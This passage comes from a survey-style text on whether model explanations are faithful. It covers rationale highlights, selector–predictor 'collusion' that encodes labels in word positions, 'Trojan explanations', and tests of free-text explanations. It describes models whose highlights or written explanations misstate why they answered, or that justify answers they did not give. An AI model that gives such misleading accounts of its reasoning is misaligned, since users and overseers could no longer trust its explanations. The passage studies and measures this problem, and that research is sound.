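If k is 0.05, t is −0.04 and the mask value is 0. If k is 0.95, t is 1.04 and the mask value is 1. A k of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.5, which dims the word without removing it. Gradients can pass through this calculation, and researchers can set the share of text they want the model to select. On the beer reviews, the share of selected words in the right sentences rose to 98.1% for appearance and from about 80% to 89.8% for palate. But mask values between 0 and 1 can still occur after training, in which case the predictor receives a dimmed word. A printed highlight that marks words only as selected or unselected doesn't show how much the model dimmed them.

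FRESH, which Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) presented in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoids joint training altogether:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and compute an importance score for every token, for instance from attention or gradients.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, of each text.
3. Train a new classifier on these extracts only, and use it to give the answers.

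The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because a second classifier makes the final prediction. The second classifier receives only the extracted text, so Jain and colleagues call the result faithful by construction.

### What the guarantee covers

A later paper by Yu and colleagues, *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), calls the advantage of this design "certification of exclusion", meaning that an unselected word is guaranteed to contribute nothing to the prediction. This guarantee holds however complicated the predictor is, and it doesn't require a deletion test. Highlights extracted from a model that has already been trained don't come with such a guarantee.

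The guarantee applies to the predictor, though, and the predictor is only half of the model. The whole computation is

answer = predictor(selector(x) ⊙ x)

where ⊙ means applying the mask to the text. The text x appears twice, and its first appearance is inside the selector, which reads every word. An unselected word therefore has no direct part in the predictor's output, but it can still change the answer by changing which words the selector passes on. Jain and colleagues want faithful explanations partly because, without them, nobody can know whether a model exploits a sensitive feature such as gender. If FRESH leaves "she" out of a highlight, the final classifier certainly didn't use that word. The importance scores that determined the highlight may have depended on it.

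The design also does not guarantee that the selected words are the best evidence in the text. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics* illustrates this with a two-sentence text whose first sentence is more informative. The payoffs below are negative losses, so a number closer to zero is better.

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector passes sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
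| Selector passes sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

If the selector starts out by passing sentence 2, the predictor learns to use sentence 2. Switching to sentence 1, the better sentence, would then lower the payoff from −2 to −10, because the predictor has never learned to use it. Both parts therefore keep using sentence 2. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that sentence 1 contained weaker evidence.

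### Highlights as a code

Yu and colleagues describe a more serious failure, in which the selector passes the first word of a text whenever the right label is 0 and the last word whenever it is 1. The predictor can then get every label right from the word's position, without using its meaning. The highlight is as short as possible and sufficient for the prediction, but it doesn't explain why the label fits the text. Researchers often call this collusion, though it requires no intent to deceive. Training rewards correct labels and short highlights, and encoding the label in the word's position achieves both.

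They found signs of this in the model of Lei and colleagues. In reviews of beers' appearance, the model tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text. This evidence is only suggestive, since a reviewer may really dislike a beer for being yellow.

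In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg use the name "Trojan explanations" for highlights that carry information in ways a reader wouldn't expect. The label could be encoded in the positions of the selected words, the number of commas or capital letters, or the absence of evidence for the other labels. To see whether such signals exist, they trained a separate classifier to predict a select-predict model's decision from the mask alone, a row of ones and zeros without any words. The table gives the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly. A dash marks a model they could not train properly.

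| | Chance | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| News topics (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |

For the film reviews, the Lei model's mask revealed the decision 69.1% of the time. FRESH leaked less on three of the four datasets, but training its parts separately did not eliminate the leak. This makes sense, because FRESH gets its importance scores from a classifier that has already processed the full text and predicted a label.

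In a second experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg measured the highlights' length and counted their punctuation marks and capital letters. These features predicted the Lei model's decisions on the film reviews 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same features of the full texts, so selecting the highlights had made meaningless features more informative.

Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that nothing stops the predictor from using the signal, not that it does. The mask could predict the label even if the selector isn't encoding it. If unhappy reviewers tend to put their verdict in the last paragraph, a selector that only marks the words that support the label will mark words near the end of negative reviews, and a classifier could learn this from the mask. The chance figures also assume that the model gives every label equally often. If it called 60% of reviews positive, always guessing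 "positive" would be right 60% of the time. To show that a predictor relies on the code, researchers would have to change the pattern while keeping the words, and see whether the predictor's answer changes.

### Checking the words left behind

To counter collusion, Yu and colleagues add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the unselected words. They train the selector to help the predictor and hinder the complement predictor. If the selector passes only a meaningless first or last word, all the real evidence remains among the unselected words, so the complement predictor does well and the selector's loss rises.

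They tested this on short passages about beers' appearance, with highlights of about eight words. One of their selectors, which they call introspective, was especially prone to collusion because it predicted the label from the full text before choosing any words. The table shows how accurately a predictor could recover the label from the highlight and from the remaining words.

| | Accuracy from highlight | Accuracy from remaining words |
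|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Introspective selector | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

Without the remedy, the introspective selector's highlights were almost as good as the full text, which gave 87.1%, yet removing them lowered accuracy less than removing random words. The highlights must have carried the label in some way other than by containing the important evidence. With the complement predictor, accuracy from the remaining words fell to 73.6%, a large improvement but still far above the 51.3% that remained when the highlight covered the whole passage.

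A selector can also meet the condition set by the complement predictor while still using a code. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a selector that passes on all the relevant evidence plus a signal in the first one or two words. Little evidence remains outside the highlight, so the complement predictor fails as intended, but the main predictor can use the signal and ignore the rest of the highlight. They note that the additional words make the problem harder to notice because the highlight looks reasonable.

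### A good word selected for a hidden reason

The selector can also control the answer by highlighting a word whose ordinary meaning supports that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. They imagine a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was disappointed only that it was so short. The model wrongly labels the review negative and highlights "disappointed".

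In their story, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews in the training data than "disappointed" is, since people also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the answer to positive. But the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country as their reason. So the selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

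An ambiguous word can be enough for the predictor because the selector controls when the predictor sees it. Suppose "disappointed" appears in 100 training reviews, 60 negative and 40 positive. A predictor that received the word from all 100 could be only 60% confident that a review was negative. If the selector passes the word on only from reviews it already classifies as negative, the predictor receives it almost entirely with negative labels. It then learns to be nearly certain, because the word now reliably indicates how the selector classified the review.

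The exclusion guarantee holds in this example because "Iran" never reaches the predictor, but the country still affected the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the process as "predict-select-predict", with the first prediction hidden inside the selector.

A complement predictor might help here, since it could learn to predict negative labels from the leftover word "Iran", which would encourage the selector to include it. But training the selector to imitate human highlights encourages it to leave the word out, so the outcome would depend on which effect was stronger.

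Another of their invented examples, which involves no objectionable word, is a long review of a book holder that praises its strength and size but complains about its price and loose clamps. One model highlights only "nice" and predicts a positive rating. Another highlights enough of the review to summarize it and makes the same prediction. In the first model, the predictor received only the word "nice", so any weighing of the good points against the bad must have happened in the selector. If a customer objected that this model had ignored the loose clamps, the highlight would not show whether it had.

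### Correlations created by selection

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* how a code can develop even if the original data contain no misleading clues. In one example, which they say they picked for effect, a standard select-predict model highlighted a single full stop in a positive beer review.

Suppose that every review contains full stops and half of the reviews are positive. A full stop then gives no information about the label. Early in training, however, the selector might happen to pass on a full stop from 60 positive reviews and 40 negative ones. Among the highlights that the predictor receives, a full stop now goes with a positive label 60% of the time, so the predictor starts to treat it as a positive sign. The selector can then reduce its cost by passing on full stops from positive reviews more often, which strengthens the correlation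 in the next round. In symbols,

P(positive | the text contains a full stop) = 0.5

P(positive | the selector passes on a full stop) > 0.5

The training cost depends only on the second probability, and the selector can change that one.

Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor learns from meaningless fragments by having a selector pick a random tenth of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. To check whether the fragments contained real evidence, they gave them to a predictor trained on full reviews, which was right only about 58% of the time. They conclude that the first predictor had learned to treat trivial patterns as signs of the label.

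This conclusion seems right, but the experiment shows only part of the feedback loop. The predictor trained on fragments did poorly on new reviews, so it had probably memorised accidental patterns, which a random selector can't reinforce. The 58% may also understate how much evidence the fragments contained, because a predictor trained on full reviews has never learned to deal with fragments. The experiment does establish that high training accuracy is no evidence that a highlight contains a reason.

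Their remedy adds an attacker, a second selector with the opposite goal. It works in two alternating steps:

1. The attacker learns to choose words from each review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as positive, the attacker can take one from a negative review and get the answer "positive".
2. The predictor learns to give each label equal probability, 50% each for two labels, when it receives the attacker's words. This removes the full stop's value as a signal, and the selector has to find something else.

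Genuine evidence should survive this, since a thoroughly negative review contains few positive words for the attacker to use. Mixed reviews are harder, because the attacker can find real praise in a negative review, and the predictor then learns to discount such praise. Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor still gives at least 75% confidence to a genuine positive sign, provided the sign is at least as common in positive texts as in negative ones. In the worst case, half of the predictor's training pushes its confidence towards 100% and half towards 50%, which averages to 75%.

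The attacker could fool the predictor for a large share of the reviews without the second step, which reduced its success rate to around 50%. The fall is encouraging, but some of it was to be expected because the second step trains the predictor to give this kind of undecided answer. Overlap with human highlights improved in all nine comparisons with the standard model on beer reviews, by up to 9 points on a scale of 100. This measure of plausibility is better suited to explaining how texts relate to their labels in the data, which is Liu and colleagues' aim, than to explaining a particular model.

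Other researchers have tried to prevent codes by changing what the predictor learns. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that training a selector and a predictor together allows the selection to encode the prediction. Their method, REAL-X, trains its predictor to estimate how likely each label is given any subset of the input. The predictor's response to a full stop should then depend on what full stops indicate across the data rather than on how one selector uses them. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) pairs a cooperative selector with an adversarial one, much as Liu and colleagues do, but gives the classifier no indication of which one chose its input. The classifier may answer "Don't know!", and the paper derives formal guarantees under certain assumptions.

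All of these methods make it harder for a meaningless highlight to determine the answer. None of them would necessarily expose the selector in the Iran example, because "disappointed" is real evidence of a negative review. An attacker that searches for words that mislead the predictor can reveal how the predictor responds to "disappointed", but not why the selector picked it out.

### Answering first and checking the highlight afterwards

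Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. In their predict-select-verify design, the predictor answers from the full text before a selector looks for a highlight, so the selector can't influence the answer. The system then checks that the same predictor gives the same answer from the highlight alone.

A predict-select-verify model also avoids the loss of accuracy seen in select-predict models, since it gives the full-text classifier's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg collected results for select-predict models and compared them with similar classifiers given the full text. On the IMDB film reviews, the select-predict models made 13% to 22% more errors, depending on the model, although the underlying networks were not always the same.

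This design gives up the guarantee that unmarked words had no influence on the answer. The predictor has used every word, so an unmarked word may have been decisive. If the Iran review went through this system, the predictor could answer "negative" because of "Iran", the selector could offer "disappointed", and the check would succeed. Jacovi and Goldberg would not count this as a failure, because the highlight is presented only as evidence that supports the answer, not as all the evidence the predictor used. That describes more accurately what the reader gets, but it also makes the highlight a post hoc explanation that has passed a test of sufficiency.

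Many highlights would pass the same test, including "nice" for the book holder. To get more informative ones, Jacovi and Goldberg ask why the model gave its label rather than a particular alternative. The system starts with a highlight that leads the predictor to the alternative, then searches for the smallest addition that restores the original label. In one example, a news article describes a software flaw in Siemens phones that might reduce the company's earnings. The model classified the article as science and technology, but without the headline it classified it correctly as business. Adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the error. A developer could then look for other articles in which a few words of a headline outweigh the text below.

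Zheng and colleagues object that the check runs the predictor on texts with missing words, where its answers may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg partly anticipate this objection by including randomly masked texts in the predictor's training, as Hase and colleagues recommend for deletion tests. Even then, the check shows only that the highlight could have led to the answer.

### Why the selector chose those words

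Zheng and colleagues trace the failures of select-predict models to the selector, and they show how to build a model whose whole decision is hidden in the selector. An ordinary classifier first labels the full text. A simple rule then picks the three most positive words if the label is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative. A second classifier learns to reproduce the label from these three words. Finally, a single neural network learns to imitate the first classifier and the rule together, and replaces them as the selector.

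The finished system looks like any other select-predict model. Its highlights contain sensible words, and the exclusion guarantee applies in full. But the first classifier's unexplained decision determines the answer, and no one can tell this from the highlights. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accepting a highlight without knowing why the selector chose it is much like accepting an ordinary classifier's answer without an explanation.

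They also tested how predictable real selectors are. In sentences from film reviews, they replaced one word with another of the same meaning, such as "story" with "narrative". People checked 100 replacements and found that in 91 the sentiment stayed the same and the same highlight was still adequate. Among cases where the model's answer stayed the same, the highlight changed for 33.5% of replacements with the Bastings model and 22.6% with the Lei model. Most of these changes affected a single word. In the Lei model it was usually the replaced word, but in the Bastings model more than 70% of the changes affected other words, often five or more words away.

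These changes show that the selector responds to differences that people consider irrelevant. The highlights are still true, since the predictor did receive different words. Graduate students with a background in machine learning could not work out the pattern. After studying ten of a model's real decisions, they matched highlights to the original and altered versions of new sentences and got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give about 40. They had seen both the sentences and the highlights, which is all that a user of such a model normally sees. The study is too small to rule out a slight ability to predict the selector.

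A developer could apply LIME or gradients to the selector to find which words led it to choose "disappointed", and the answer might be "Iran". But this highlight would come from a finished model, with no guarantee that the other words were excluded, and the developer would again have to test whether it was faithful.

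## Free-text explanations and how models come to write them

One question in the commonsense dataset CoS-E asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. The choices are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". A highlight could mark "hamburger" and "friends", but the answer depends on the fact that eating with friends is usually enjoyable, which the question doesn't state. The annotator's free-text explanation states this: "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time."

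In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced CoS-E and compared its highlights with its free-text explanations. They gave BERT either the highlights or the free text, with or without the question, and measured how often it picked the right answer from three choices.

| | Explanation without the question | Explanation with the question |
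|---|---|---|
| Highlight | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Free text | 84.5% | 89.8% |

BERT scored 63.8% with the question alone. So highlights raised accuracy by about 6 points, even though they only repeat words of the question, and free text raised it by 26. But the annotators knew the right answer, and 58% of their explanations contain it. When Rajani and colleagues used only explanations that share no word with any answer choice, accuracy was 67.6%. Much of the advantage of free text probably came from naming the answer, and a smaller part from supplying the missing commonsense.

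### How people wrote the training data

The workers who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI highlighted words first and then wrote a sentence. Camburu and colleagues wanted the sentence to state the link between the keywords, so they required workers to reuse at least half of the highlighted words and add others. They also asked for explanations that make sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women" instead of "It cannot be inferred they are women".

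Some workers filled in templates like "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". The researchers found such explanations for 11% of the dataset and had workers replace them. They estimated a final error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, where the hypothesis often repeats part of the premise and leaves little to explain. The explanations still largely follow 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović don't regard this as a fault, since the task itself may call for explanations with a regular structure.

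CoS-E had fewer controls. Workers saw a question, its choices and the correct answer. They highlighted words in the question and wrote at least four words in reply to "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the correct answer they had been shown, not a model's prediction. Version 1.0 has 7,610 training questions with three choices each, and version 1.11 has 9,741 with five. Rajani and colleagues found that people shown only the explanation and the choices picked the annotator's answer 52% of the time.

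### Learning to write like the annotators

Rajani and colleagues trained GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, to write similar explanations. If c is the question with its choices and e₁ to eₙ are the words of the human explanation, training maximises

log P(e₁ | c) + log P(e₂ | c, e₁) + … + log P(eₙ | c, e₁, …, eₙ₋₁)

The sum grows when the model gives each of the annotator's words a higher probability.

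One version of the model writes an explanation before there is an answer, and the other is given an answer and continues after the word "because". The two versions often wrote identical explanations or ones that differed only in word order. People who saw only the explanation guessed the answer correctly 42% of the time with either version, so the text gave little sign of whether the explanation or the answer came first.

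Camburu and colleagues trained a single network to do both jobs by minimising

loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

with α = 0.6. The first term penalises wrong labels and the second penalises departures from the human explanation. No term penalises an explanation for misdescribing how the network chose its label. The network imitated the annotators' wording well: its overlap with human explanations was 22.40 on a standard measure, almost the same as the 22.51 between annotators. But when the researchers read its explanations for 80 correctly labelled pairs, they judged only 34.68% correct.

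Current models write an explanation when a user asks for one, and they don't need a special dataset to do so. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, had models answer questions and then explain their answers step by step. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers gave it the correct answer and had it explain that instead. They wanted good worked examples for later prompts, and on average the new explanations worked better than the originals. The procedure also shows that a model can readily justify an answer it did not choose.

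*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives further reasons to doubt the explanations a model writes on request. The model generates them like any other text, without access to a record of how it made the prediction, and it may adapt them to what the user seems to want. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so the explanation may be for a different decision from the one the user wanted to understand.

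### Explanations that have to stand alone

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared two designs built from the 220-million-parameter version of T5, a language model. The first is a pipeline, the free-text counterpart of a select-predict model. One T5 reads the question and writes an explanation, and a second T5 picks an answer using only the explanation and the answer choices. The second design is a single self-rationalizing T5.

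A pipeline works well only if the explanation contains enough information to answer the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions by giving the answering model human explanations. The table shows that model's accuracy in percent, with the first column calculated from the gains they report.

| | Original input alone | Human explanation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
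| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 97.67 | 98.72 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16 | 84.84 | 90.42 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75 | 68.63 | 80.84 |

If the explanations were sufficient, adding the question would make no difference. It made a difference of only about 1 point on e-SNLI, but 5.58 points on the first version of CoS-E and 12.21 on the second. People normally explain an answer to someone who knows the question, so they leave out what the question already states. Without the question, the second T5 has the different task of deciding which of "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" goes best with a remark about hamburgers and friends.

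The gap on e-SNLI is probably small because annotators were told to write self-contained sentences. Even so, some e-SNLI explanations fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park", and also why "A woman is in the park" contradicts "There is no person in the park". Careless annotation may account for part of the gap on CoS-E, since the repeated sentence about rivers and valleys can't be sufficient for many of the questions it accompanies.

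Giving the second model the question as well would supply the missing information, but the model could then answer without using the explanation. This happened in the system of Rajani and colleagues. For a question about where to store spare linens, the system generated the explanation that a "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", but its classifier, given this explanation, still did not choose "dresser drawers".

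Pipelines also have trouble writing the explanation. When Wiegreffe and colleagues replaced the human explanations with generated ones, the same answering model did worse with the pipeline's texts than with those of the self-rationalizing model:

| | Written by the pipeline | Written by the self-rationalizing model |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 89.11 | 90.52 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 53.47 | 62.00 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 45.45 | 53.15 |

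They think this happens because the first T5 has to choose an answer before it can write an explanation for it, although it was never trained on the answers. *NILE* (2020) avoids this hidden choice by generating one explanation for every possible label and then choosing a label, so it also writes explanations for the labels it rejects.

Results differed for the older networks of Camburu and colleagues. In their best version, explaining first lowered label accuracy from 83.96% to 81.71% but raised the share of correct explanations from 34.68% to 64.27%. The comparison is biased towards explaining first, because they tuned the label-first network only for label accuracy and gave it no attention mechanism, which the best version had. Without attention, explaining first produced 49.8% correct explanations.

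### Two tests of a self-rationalizing model

The self-rationalizing T5 answers better than the pipeline and has half as many parameters, but its design doesn't make the answer depend on the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore tested whether the two outputs are at least associated inside the model.

For the first test, they added random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. If the noise changed the answers but left the explanations intact, or the reverse, the two outputs could hardly come from closely linked processes. They counted changed answers and measured the explanations with the score

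quality = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone

where separate T5 models, trained to predict the correct answer, provide both accuracies.

On the hamburger question, T5 still answered "have fun" at a noise variance of 10 and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At a variance of 20, it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality reached its lowest point at 20. The other two datasets led to the same conclusion.

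The second test asks whether the same input words matter for both outputs:

1. Use gradients to score how strongly each input word affects the words of the answer, and separately how strongly it affects the words of the explanation.
2. Mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that matter most for the answer, train a new model on the masked texts, and measure the quality of its explanations.
3. Mask the words that matter most for the explanation, train another model, and measure the accuracy of its answers.
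4. Compare both results with masking random words.

On all three datasets, masking the words that mattered for the answer harmed the explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered for the explanation also harmed the answers more than random masking did.

T5 therefore passed both tests. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. "Hamburger" and "friends" matter both for answering the question and for writing a sensible sentence about it. Two separate networks, one trained only to answer and the other only to explain, would probably both depend on these words, and heavy noise would ruin the output of both. Running the tests on such a pair would show how much agreement arises without any shared reasoning.

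Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, also suspect that T5 passed because the thresholds were loose. In the second test, for example, a notable difference from random masking in one direction was enough to pass. They argue that these and similar tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because the tests don't establish what the model's reasoning was.

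### The score used in both tests

Both tests depend on the quality score, a form of simulatability (how well an observer with the explanation can predict the model's output). Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, set three requirements for scores of this kind:

- The model's predicted label, offered as its own explanation, should get the highest score, because nothing agrees with the label better than the label itself.
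- Changing an explanation's meaning should change the score, and rewording it should not.
- The score for the label as its own explanation should stay about the same however accurate the model is.

Of the four scores they assessed, the one from Wiegreffe and colleagues did best overall on the second requirement but poorly on the others. On e-SNLI, it averaged −1.70 when the explanation was just the label, with large differences between training runs. This means that telling the observing model the label helped it no more than giving it no explanation. The score also differed by about 20 points between pairs that T5 had labelled correctly and pairs it had labelled wrongly.

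Chan and colleagues attribute such failures to the observing models' earlier training on other text, which makes it hard to separate what an explanation contributes from what the observer had already learned. They instead train observers from random parameters to predict the label the model gave, right or wrong. On e-SNLI, this raised the score for the label as its own explanation to 54.77 and cut the 20-point difference to 1.85. But an observer without that earlier training resembles T5 less, so its response to an explanation is weaker evidence about T5.

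*FRAME* did not repeat the two tests with the new score, so T5 might pass them again. Even then, such a score would be limited, because under the first requirement an explanation that explains nothing, such as "contradiction" for the label "contradiction", should receive the best possible mark.

### Contradictory explanations from one model

Comparing a model's explanations with each other avoids the need for an observer. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for contradictions in the best explain-then-predict network from the e-SNLI study:

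1. They trained a reverse model that receives a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis to match.
2. They turned each explanation from the original network into a contradictory one, by deleting "not" or switching templates. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep".
3. They gave the contradictory explanation to the reverse model to get a new hypothesis.
4. They ran the original network on the new hypothesis and checked whether it wrote one of the contradictory explanations word for word.

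For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the network explained one label with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". The only relevant change was in the hypothesis, from "A guy is outside in the snow" to "The guy is outside". The search started from 9,824 test items and found 540 distinct contradictory pairs. The researchers checked a sample and estimated that about 443 of the pairs had realistic hypotheses. The true number may be higher because they counted only exact matches, though they failed to find any contradictions by hand.

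When a model's explanations contradict each other, something is wrong, but the explanations may still be faithful. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that answers questions about a picture. Asked whether there is an animal, it answers yes, because there is a dog, but asked whether there is a husky, it answers no, because there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog when processing the first question but not the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the fault would lie in the model's recognition of dogs.

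The snowboarding network is similar, because its second part predicts the label from the explanation alone. The explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside" was false, but the second part did predict "contradiction" from it. The explanation doesn't show why the first part wrote it, just as a highlight from a select-predict model doesn't show why the selector chose it.

Researchers can look for contradictions between current models' explanations and answers by asking follow-up questions. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) generate these questions automatically from the explanation. In one example, a model is asked who is giving at a charity dinner, where a Jewish guest is donating items and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers. It writes that the Jewish guest is "giving items" but answers that the Sikh guest is giving. A natural follow-up is whether donating items is giving.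 Villa and colleagues don't treat consistency as a substitute for faithfulness, and a model that always gave the same false account of its reasoning would pass a consistency test.

### Separate routes to the answer and the explanation

Camburu and colleagues also trained networks that read only the hypothesis. One predicted 66 of 100 labels correctly, but another wrote correct explanations for only about 7 of the same 100 pairs. They concluded that accidental clues help much less with explanations than with labels.

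This is reassuring about a network that has only clues to work from, but a network that reads both sentences could take its label from a clue like "nobody" in the hypothesis and write its explanation by comparing the sentences. The label and the explanation would be correct, and both terms of the training loss would be low, but the explanation would describe a comparison that played no part in choosing the label. This is the central difficulty with free text. Wiegreffe and colleagues warned that one network can produce its label and its explanation by separate processes, and that training on human explanations does nothing to connect them.

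Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the two routes may share no parameters, and that a model could contradict itself even if they shared some. Finding shared parameters would therefore not show that an explanation is faithful, and nobody has established how much overlap a faithful explanation requires.

A chat model computes its explanation after the answer is already in the text. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks whether this computation reuses whatever produced the answer or reconstructs a story from the answer alone. Experiments on the internal activity of small models did not settle the question.

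Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compared the importance of input words to answers and to explanations on a much larger scale, with two Llama 3 models and 428,000 explanations. They sampled five explanations for each answer, ranked the input words by their importance to the answer and to each explanation, and computed the correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). With LIME importance scores, the correlation averaged 0.18 for the larger model on one set of commonsense questions. The best of each answer's five explanations averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05.

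All five had the same answer, so this spread came entirely from the explanations. If a user had seen only one explanation, its agreement with the answer would have depended partly on chance. The average also depends on the method, and was 0.42 with integrated gradients. Training the models to prefer the better-matching explanations raised the agreement, but gains under one scoring method did not carry over to the other. A model may therefore learn to score higher on one measure without producing its explanations and answers in more similar ways.

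*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help an observer predict its behaviour better than another model's explanations of the same answers do. The paper found this in all five model families it tested and suggests that models have privileged access to their own reasoning. The explanations do seem to contain information about the particular model, but that information could concern its general habits rather than how it reached a given answer.

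## Does the text mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can't look up why a language model gave an answer, but they can change the input and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model labels a sentence pair neutral, a researcher adds one word, and the model now labels the pair a contradiction. The added word changed the label, so an explanation of the new label should mention it. This is the simplest notion of faithfulness for free text, and it lets researchers test an explanation against a cause they introduced.

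*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls this explanatory faithfulness: the explanation reflects how the model decided. It distinguishes this from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the written text. An explanation written after the answer can reflect how the model decided, but the answer can't depend on it.

### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, turned this idea into a test:

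1. The model labels an input and explains the label.
2. A second model, the editor, inserts a few words that are meant to change the label. It tries four places in the text, with four candidate insertions at each.
3. If the label changes, the researchers look for the inserted words in the new explanation.
4. If none of them appears, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the editor changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model changed its answer to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

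Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5 on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence violates common sense. They used the editor and random adjectives and adverbs, and found an insertion that changed the label for 57% to 67% of the items. For those items, the explanation didn't mention the inserted words 49% to 58% of the time on e-SNLI, 82% to 88% on CoS-E and 74% to 84% on ComVE. The test looks for the exact words, so it could miss a paraphrase, but one of the researchers read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases.

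These figures cover only explanations of labels that an insertion had changed, and a longer search would probably find more such cases. The paper stresses that they do not estimate how often the models' explanations are unfaithful in general. The comparison between designs is more informative. Some models produced the label and the explanation together, while others used one network to explain and another to predict from the input and the explanation. No design was consistently more faithful, although Camburu and colleagues had expected separate networks that explain first to do better.

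An inserted word can also change the answer indirectly. "Blue" might have made the model treat "tall" differently, in which case "A man is not a tall person" could accurately report a very bad reason. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the explanation should still mention the inserted word, because adding it changed the label. That is reasonable if the reader wants to know what would change the answer, but less convincing if the explanation is supposed to describe the computation.

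### Counting mentions of words that had no effect

A model can pass the insertion test by repeating the entire input as its explanation. Such an explanation always mentions the inserted word but doesn't show which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count how often explanations mention insertions that had no influence.

Suppose researchers make 100 insertions, with these results:

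| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 12 | 8 |
| Did not change the answer | 16 | 64 |

The test of Atanasova and colleagues uses only the first row and finds 8 of 20 explanations unfaithful, or 40%. The correlation between influence and mention uses all four numbers:

(12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) = 640 / 1,796 ≈ 0.36

The numbers under the root are the row and column totals. A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the insertions that changed the answer, and 0 would mean that whether an explanation mentions an insertion is unrelated to whether the insertion changed the answer.

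If the model repeats the whole input every time, the first row becomes 20 and 0, and the second becomes 80 and 0. The insertion test finds no unfaithful explanations. In the correlation, the top of the fraction is 20 × 0 − 0 × 80 = 0, so the model gets no credit. (Strictly, the bottom is also 0, and researchers treat the result as no correlation.)

The 2024 paper also measures how strongly each insertion affects the answer. An inserted word that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% may change the answer, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, even though its effect is much larger. Siegel and colleagues take half the sum of the absolute changes in all the labels' probabilities and correlate it with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The table shows both scores for Llama 2 70B when it answered before explaining. ECQA is a commonsense dataset whose human explanations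 are longer than those in CoS-E.

| | Influential insertions left out | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
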